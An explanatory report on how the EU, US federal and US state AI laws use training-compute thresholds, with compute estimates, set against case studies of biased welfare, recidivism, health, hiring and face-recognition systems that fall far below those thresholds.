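# Training-compute thresholds and the harms of smaller AI models

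## How laws use training compute

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) give models extra scrutiny based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold, 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, has additional duties, such as assessing the model for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Critics object that these compute thresholds write into law the belief that larger scale makes AI more dangerous, and that they leave out small systems that discriminate between job applicants or identify faces in a crowd. Defenders answer that compute is a practical first filter for the most capable models and that nobody meant it to catch every harm. The dispute roughly divides people who worry most about what AI already does to people from those who worry most about catastrophe, such as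 a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. Many people worry about both, but the two camps disagree about which harms regulators should address first.

### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, measure how wrong its output was, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the error slightly smaller. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Computers usually store the numbers in a format called floating point, so training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

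FLOP here is a count of operations, but chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, and people often confuse the two. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article that defends thresholds as a trigger for further scrutiny, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of laws on advanced models, mistakenly expands the unit as operations "per second". A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can use the same amount of compute as a fast one that runs for a week, and the laws treat them alike.

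Nobody has to tally the operations one by one. For a typical language model a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers this formula and cite a 2020 paper on scaling by Kaplan and colleagues for it.

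The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token the model processes in training. The first two occur on the way forward, when the computer multiplies an incoming signal by the parameter and adds the result to a running total. The other four occur when the computer passes the error backward through the model. It uses two to work out how the incoming signal should have differed, so that it can correct the earlier layers, and two to work out how the parameter itself should change.

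Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, shows the formula at work. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the main American threshold of 10^26. The model is therefore above the threshold for regulation in the EU but below it in California. By the same arithmetic, Meta's training run passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

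The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P should include only the parameters used for each token. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a long text to one another, which is a small share of the total in large models.

Developers can instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved. In the Commission's example, an image generator with a billion parameters takes 200,000 chip-hours to train, at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't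 affect whether Llama 3.1 405B crosses the EU threshold, but a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could fall on either side of it.

A bigger source of disagreement is which stages of development to count in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They omit test runs and later fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts the model. Lawmakers have had to choose their own rules, which are not all the same.

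### The US executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in any government's rules. It counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by changing number formats. It did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. The lower threshold was an attempt to account for the kind of danger at issue, evidently in the belief that even a small model could be worrying if it had learned the right subject. None of the later laws discussed here has copied it.

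Companies with models above either threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the stored parameters, which a thief could copy), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, so officials could have changed the thresholds without going to Congress. The figures of 10^26 and 10^23 applied until the Secretary set those conditions.

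President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and the first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. By that account, no released model exceeded the general threshold while the order was in force. The reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so a company could have to report well before any release. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order, and American state legislators have used it ever since.

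### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of June 2024 uses training compute for only some of its rules. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act's bans and its list of high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. They apply to systems of any size. The chapter that uses training compute covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Two compute figures matter for these models, 10^23 and 10^25.

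The lower figure comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, not the Act itself, and is an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model meets the indicator if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the number on estimates of the training compute of eight widely used models with very roughly a billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had proposed a different value during the public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several smaller models from universities and research non-profits were poor examples of what the Act should cover.

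A model's actual abilities override the indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and one that performs a wide range of tasks is included even if it falls below 10^23. A face-recognition model produces neither language nor pictures from text, so it would not meet the indicator at any size.

Under Article 53, the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

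#### The presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has estimated that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

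The count for this test is cumulative and includes the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded. The guidelines let developers leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of separate "reward models" that grade another model's answers. Developers may also leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This last exclusion matters a lot for small but capable models. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

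A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long in advance, the guidelines call for an estimate of training compute before the main training run starts, so notice may be due before the model is trained.

The developer may attach arguments that its model does not deserve the systemic-risk label, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing good safeguards will not work, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. A more promising argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. This argument gets stronger as a model ages, because the most advanced models keep improving. Llama 3.1 405B, far behind the best models by late 2026, looks like a fair candidate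 for it.

Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists them as model evaluation (including adversarial testing), assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity for both the model and the hardware it runs on. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. No formal technical standard exists as an alternative, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested one for these models.

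#### Designation below the line

The Commission may also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk tier if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. The criteria in Annex XIII to the Act include the model's parameters, data, compute, and types of input and output, as well as its capabilities and reach. According to the Commission, autonomy and the use of software tools can be decisive. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

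This power partly addresses the critics' complaint, because it lets officials consider more than training compute. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and only if they are about as capable as the most advanced ones. A program that only ranks job applicants meets neither condition, no matter how many people it ranks.

#### Modified models

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

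For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, enough to put a new model over the systemic-risk threshold, and still not meet the one-third criterion. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking". If the original developer does the further training, the Commission regards the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue.

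#### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Commission drafts itself but that Parliament and the member states can block. It can revise the 10^23 indicator more easily, by rewriting its own guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

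The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended the Act but left the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Article 51, which sets the threshold, is not marked. The Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, despite pressure from experts and national governments.

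The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

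### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to enact a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed its successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release. A frontier *developer* is defined more narrowly, as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a company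 that raises the training total of another firm's model from 9.9 × 10^25 to just over 10^26 operations has produced a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule addresses the same situation based on the size of the modification.

A developer's duties also depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.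 They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Catastrophic risk here roughly means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or power of designation. A model counts as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is. This makes the rule easy to apply but leaves no room to correct it in a particular case. When the law was new, it covered very few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the threshold, and it expected other major developers to cross it soon.

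Only the Legislature can change the definition. The Department of Technology must advise it every year, starting with recommendations due by 1 January 2027, and it collected public comments until June 2026. Under the statute, the department should follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, and it should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training begins whether the law will apply. These criteria tend to favour keeping some measure of compute, because a developer can estimate compute in advance but cannot test the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist.

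### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The original law combined a training threshold similar to California's with a floor of $100 million in compute costs, and it also covered models made by distillation. The distillation provision was the only one in these American laws that covered models below the compute threshold when they had gained capabilities from a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both the cost floor and the distillation provision and substituted California's language.

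The amended act requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. CSIS gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. An early version of the act would also have required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used any.

Illinois restored the requirement for third-party audits in SB 315, enacted in 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies it as the first state law to require them. SB 315 uses the same 10^26 definition, so the three states' laws now describe who is covered in almost the same words and differ mainly in what they require. KPMG judges that only a few companies currently meet the revenue and compute thresholds. The New York and Illinois statutes both specify the compute figure, which their legislatures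 can amend.

The federal government may displace all three laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would set a national definition at the same 10^26 threshold. The draft was not law when Maldonado described it, and in October 2026 the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still treated the three state laws as the American rules on frontier models.

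The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Law | What counts, and the line | Main duties | Who can change the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Operations used in training: 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
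| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Compute that updates parameters: 10^23, plus output of language, images or video (indicator only) | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Commission, by revising its guidelines | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Cumulative training compute: 10^25 (rebuttable), or designation below the line | The duties above, plus evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Commission, by delegated act | As above; line unchanged in the July 2026 text |
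| California SB 53 | Training plus later modifications: 10^26; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | California's definition: 10^26 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
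| Illinois SB 315 | California's definition: 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports and third-party audits | Legislature | Enacted 2026 |

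## Small systems that discriminate

Governments and companies use statistical models to choose whom to investigate, detain, treat or interview. Many of these models take so little training compute that the legal thresholds could not realistically be lowered enough to cover them.

A developer usually trains such a model on a table in which each row describes a person. One column holds the target, the outcome that the model should learn to predict. The other columns hold features, which are facts such as age or postcode. Training finds the combinations of features that went with that outcome in the past, and the model uses them to score new people.

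Discrimination can enter a model through the rows of its training data, the target it predicts or the features it uses, and in Rotterdam it entered through all three. If officials searched one neighbourhood harder than others, the rows will contain more offenders from that neighbourhood even if people everywhere break the rules equally often. The target may be a poor substitute for what the developer cares about, as when medical spending stands in for illness. Deleting the race or sex column does little good if another feature, such as language or a gap in a CV, carries much of the same information.

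### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a model, which the consultancy Accenture had helped to build, to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system and examined it with the magazine WIRED. The city handed over the code and eventually the trained model, but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts of the data as a web page, and the page's source code turned out to contain the actual records, without names.

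Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a person by a series of questions, such as whether the person is female, and ends in a number. Each new tree corrects earlier trees' errors. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees of up to nine questions each, and it combined their numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. Every year the city ranked benefit recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

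The training data covered 12,707 past investigations, PS News (2023) reported, and did not represent the city's recipients well. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% when the city picked recipients at random. Many of those not picked at random were found through anonymous tips or themed campaigns, which might cover every young man on welfare in one neighbourhood. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. Yet age influenced the score nearly three times as much as the next most influential feature, so the scores of the youngest recipients were based on a few dozen cases.

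The target label, "fraud", was also flawed because it covered accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones. The training data therefore didn't distinguish people who had misunderstood a form from people who had cheated.

The model's 315 features included case workers' subjective assessments, some of them about physical appearance, and around 20 measures of language, the strongest stand-in for ethnicity that Lighthouse Reports could identify. To measure the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the training table, gave everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran both through the model. They used the city's definition of the high-risk group, the top 10% of scores. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed only the recipients' sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as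 men to be in it.

Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but having one child on its own raised the figure by only 9%. The rest came from features that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship. Combinations of traits had a larger effect than any single trait. A data table in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many high-risk scores as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

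These tests show whom the model flagged, but not how often it was wrong about each group. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not check whether women broke the rules as often as men with the same score. Some of the gaps may reflect real differences in behaviour.

The model also performed poorly, which is reason enough to object to it however that question is settled. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If a random check finds a breach 21% of the time, a check guided by the model would find one about 32% of the time, and roughly two-thirds of the people selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

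Rotterdam wrote a script to test whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it never used the script. The city changed the model's selection of features four times. It suspended the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The city later agreed that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had suspended the model to rework it, which may be why *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) dates the model's end to 2023, after the investigation came out.

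### How far below the thresholds

The training compute of Rotterdam's model is easy to estimate. At each level of a tree, the computer goes through every feature of every record to find the question that best separates the cases. The work is therefore roughly records × features × trees × levels:

12,707 × 315 × 500 × 5 ≈ 10^10 operations

The estimate assumes that the tree has five levels. A tree with nine questions has four levels if it is balanced and nine if it is completely lopsided, and nine levels would raise the total to about 1.8 × 10^10. Many of these operations are comparisons rather than arithmetic, and sorting the data and running tests would add more.

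The central estimate puts Rotterdam's model a factor of 10^15 below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A computer that trained the model in one second would need about 32 million years to reach the threshold. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of a hundred, the model would still be a factor of 10^13 below the threshold, so these uncertainties matter little.

Even with a row of data for each of the roughly 8 billion people on Earth, the same method would take about 6 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. A threshold low enough to cover Rotterdam's model would also cover many models trained for undergraduate homework.

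A bigger model would not have made Rotterdam's system fairer. Trained on the same records, it could have predicted the labels more accurately, but the labels partly reflected whom the city had chosen to investigate, and a more flexible model would have learned that pattern too. A smaller model would not necessarily have solved the problem either. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam built a welfare-screening model with only 15 features, none of which explicitly referred to gender or racial background, and chose a type of model that is relatively easy to inspect. The city dropped it after a live pilot in 2023, when the model showed other biases after being corrected for an earlier one. Rotterdam could have improved its model most by investigating a large random sample of recipients and separating mistakes from fraud, which would have required more work by officials but almost no extra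 computing.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records, according to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*. The company kept the calculations secret.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. The percentages below are calculated from the counts for 7,214 defendants in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a medium or high score.

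| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly flagged as future criminals. Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it sorted Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. The last row of the table supports the company, since flagged defendants in both groups had nearly the same chance of rearrest. A judge would want this from the score, because otherwise the same flag would call for different treatment depending on the defendant's race. In its answer, ProPublica sided with the defendants, particularly those wrongly flagged, to whom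 the average accuracy of the flags matters little.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both standards if the two groups reoffend at different rates, even though both sound like minimum requirements. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with many levels.

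The argument takes only a few steps. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, M the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and V the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. Correct flags then make up p × (1 − M) of the group. Since correct flags are a share V of all flags, wrong flags make up p × (1 − M) × (1 − V)/V. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate F:

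F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates. If the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group, and the risk score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, the groups must have different false positive rates. In Broward County, 61% of flagged defendants reoffended, and the score missed 37% of those who reoffended. If both figures had been the same for Black and white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. The conflict would disappear if the score predicted perfectly or flagged no one, because nobody would be wrongly flagged.

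The figures for p have two problems. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%, though correcting it hardly changes the false positive rates. The more serious problem is that p measures arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from biased records, and a score can be equally predictive of arrest for both groups while passing that bias on.

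The evidence suggests that larger models would gain little accuracy here, though in principle a much more accurate one would reduce wrongful flags for everybody. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), found that a simple model with two features, age and the number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time, against about 65% for COMPAS. A more flexible model with seven features did no better. Fitting the two-feature model to several thousand records takes perhaps ten million operations, a thousand times fewer than Rotterdam's. A bigger model would be similarly limited if the facts in a defendant's file don't reveal much about what the defendant will do in the next two years.

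### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues studied a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The score did not use race as an input, yet Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the score where the hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

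The disparity arose because the developer wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but trained the algorithm to predict how much they would cost. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, in part because they had worse access to care. The algorithm predicted cost quite accurately for both groups, so checking those predictions would have revealed little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from about 18% to 47%.

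The bias came from the model's prediction target, not its size. A larger model would have predicted costs better but been just as wrong about need. The researchers worked with the developer on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This change, which did not require a larger model, reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Even a big health system stays far below any threshold with models like these. Using the same 500 trees as in Rotterdam for ten million patients with a thousand features each would take about 2.5 × 10^13 operations.

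### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The scandal broke in 2019 and brought down the government in January 2021. People often describe it as a disaster caused by an algorithm, which overstates the algorithm's role.

The tax administration used a machine-learning model as one way of choosing which parents to investigate. Lighthouse Reports recounts that the Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised two of the model's features, income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national. It remains unclear how much the model influenced the selection.

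Officials did much of the damage after the selection. Their fraud teams treated every client of a suspect childminding agency as a suspect. They also read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her own small share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to parents whose errors they labelled deliberate or grossly negligent. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 found fault with ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts.

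A model without the nationality feature might have flagged different families for investigation, which would have mattered a great deal to the families concerned. But the repayment rule would have been just as ruinous whether a larger model, a smaller model or a clerk had selected the files.

Some Dutch municipalities scored welfare recipients with a simpler tool than Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a fraud scorecard that ran as a spreadsheet. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but several municipalities kept using separate software with the same formula. Such a formula may involve no training compute.

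### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in San Francisco is hearing a large case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time.

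Workday's recruiting software may have affected very many people. The plaintiffs cite testimony that it handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, a year with about 27 million job offers. Workday reported in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected in the period at issue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it on or off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The plaintiffs allege, and Workday disputes, that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which would lead it to favour similar applicants.

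The plaintiffs also point to stand-ins for protected traits. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argues that the software can infer illness from signs such as employment gaps and patterns of medical leave. Lawyers discuss this claim on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she let the disability claim and claims under California law proceed, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. Workday said the claims were false and that its technology assesses only job qualifications. It has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that merely have unequal effects,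 according to HR Dive.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday contends that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of those who joined the group. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages.

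These are one party's arguments, but the missing ages are a serious obstacle. There were about 13 applications for every offer in 2024, so most applications would fail even without biased software, and a long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. Better evidence would compare similar older and younger applicants, at employers that used the feature and employers that didn't. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

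Workday's models may well be larger than Rotterdam's, since software that pulls skills out of free text often relies on a language model. Their size has no bearing on the legal test, which requires the plaintiffs to identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity and prove that the practice caused it. Size could still affect how the software behaves. If the plaintiffs are right about the training data, a larger model might find more hints of age in a CV, such as old job titles or turns of phrase, but a model of any size would be learning from a record of whom employers had already hired.

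## Small systems used for surveillance

Face recognition lets police, shops and border officers identify a stranger from a photograph. Training a typical face-recognition model takes far more compute than training Rotterdam's welfare model, but still less than a millionth of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. The harm depends mostly on how many faces the operator stores and searches, and on what officials do with a match.

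### How face recognition works

The software first finds the face in a photo and crops it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely copied way to train a network that produces 512 numbers per face. During training, the network must pick which of about 85,000 people each photo shows. The method makes this task artificially harder, which pushes photos of the same person closer together and photos of different people further apart. After training, the developer removes the part that picks among the 85,000 people, so the network can produce the 512 numbers for faces that were not in the training data.

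To identify someone, the software compares the new template with those in a gallery, such as a database of mugshots, and gives each pair a similarity score. Many products compare the new template with every stored one and sort the results, though some use faster methods that skip most of the comparisons.

The operator of facial recognition software can set a cut-off, so that it returns only faces that score above it and often returns none. Police have traditionally used no cut-off and instead had a person review a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that if the suspect isn't in the gallery, every face on that list belongs to an innocent person. The scores don't help the reviewer much in spotting this, because they are not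 probabilities and each developer uses its own scale.

The best face recognition software is now very accurate. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's tests, described putting a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first when he searched with later photos, including one in full profile. According to Grother, a search with a leading algorithm will succeed "100% of the time", but only if the person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old and the new image is reasonably good. Police often cannot know whether the person is in the gallery, and images from security cameras are often not good enough. Very low resolution can raise the similarity score between two different people.

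### Training compute of a face-recognition model

The number of operations needed to train such a network is roughly:

operations per image × 3 × images × passes through the data

The 3 covers the forward step of training and the backward step, which again takes about twice as many operations. *PocketNet* (2021) gives about 2.4 × 10^10 operations per image for ResNet100, a network common in face-recognition research. Deng and colleagues trained ResNet100 on 5.8 million images, in 180,000 steps of 512 images each, or about 16 passes:

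(2.4 × 10^10) × 3 × (5.8 × 10^6) × 16 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

The EU's systemic-risk threshold is about 1.5 million times higher, and the American threshold of 10^26 is about 15 million times higher. Even the EU's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models is about 15,000 times higher.

Published figures differ, but not by enough to matter. *WebFace260M* (2022) lists the same network at 12.1 billion operations per image, half as many, probably because it counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. *InterFace* (2022) used the same images but trained for 295,000 steps, or about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with two graphics cards.

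Vendors rarely publish how they train their commercial models, which may be much larger. Training a network that uses twice as much compute per image, for 20 passes over 260 million images, would take about 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU threshold is about 13,000 times higher.

### Why bigger galleries produce more false matches

A false match occurs when the software gives two different people a score above the cut-off. The false-match rate is the share of such pairs that it gets wrong. If the software compares a new face with every face in the gallery, and the person is not in it, then:

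expected false matches per search = gallery size × false-match rate

Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, each search of a gallery of 10 million faces produces an average of 10 false matches, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

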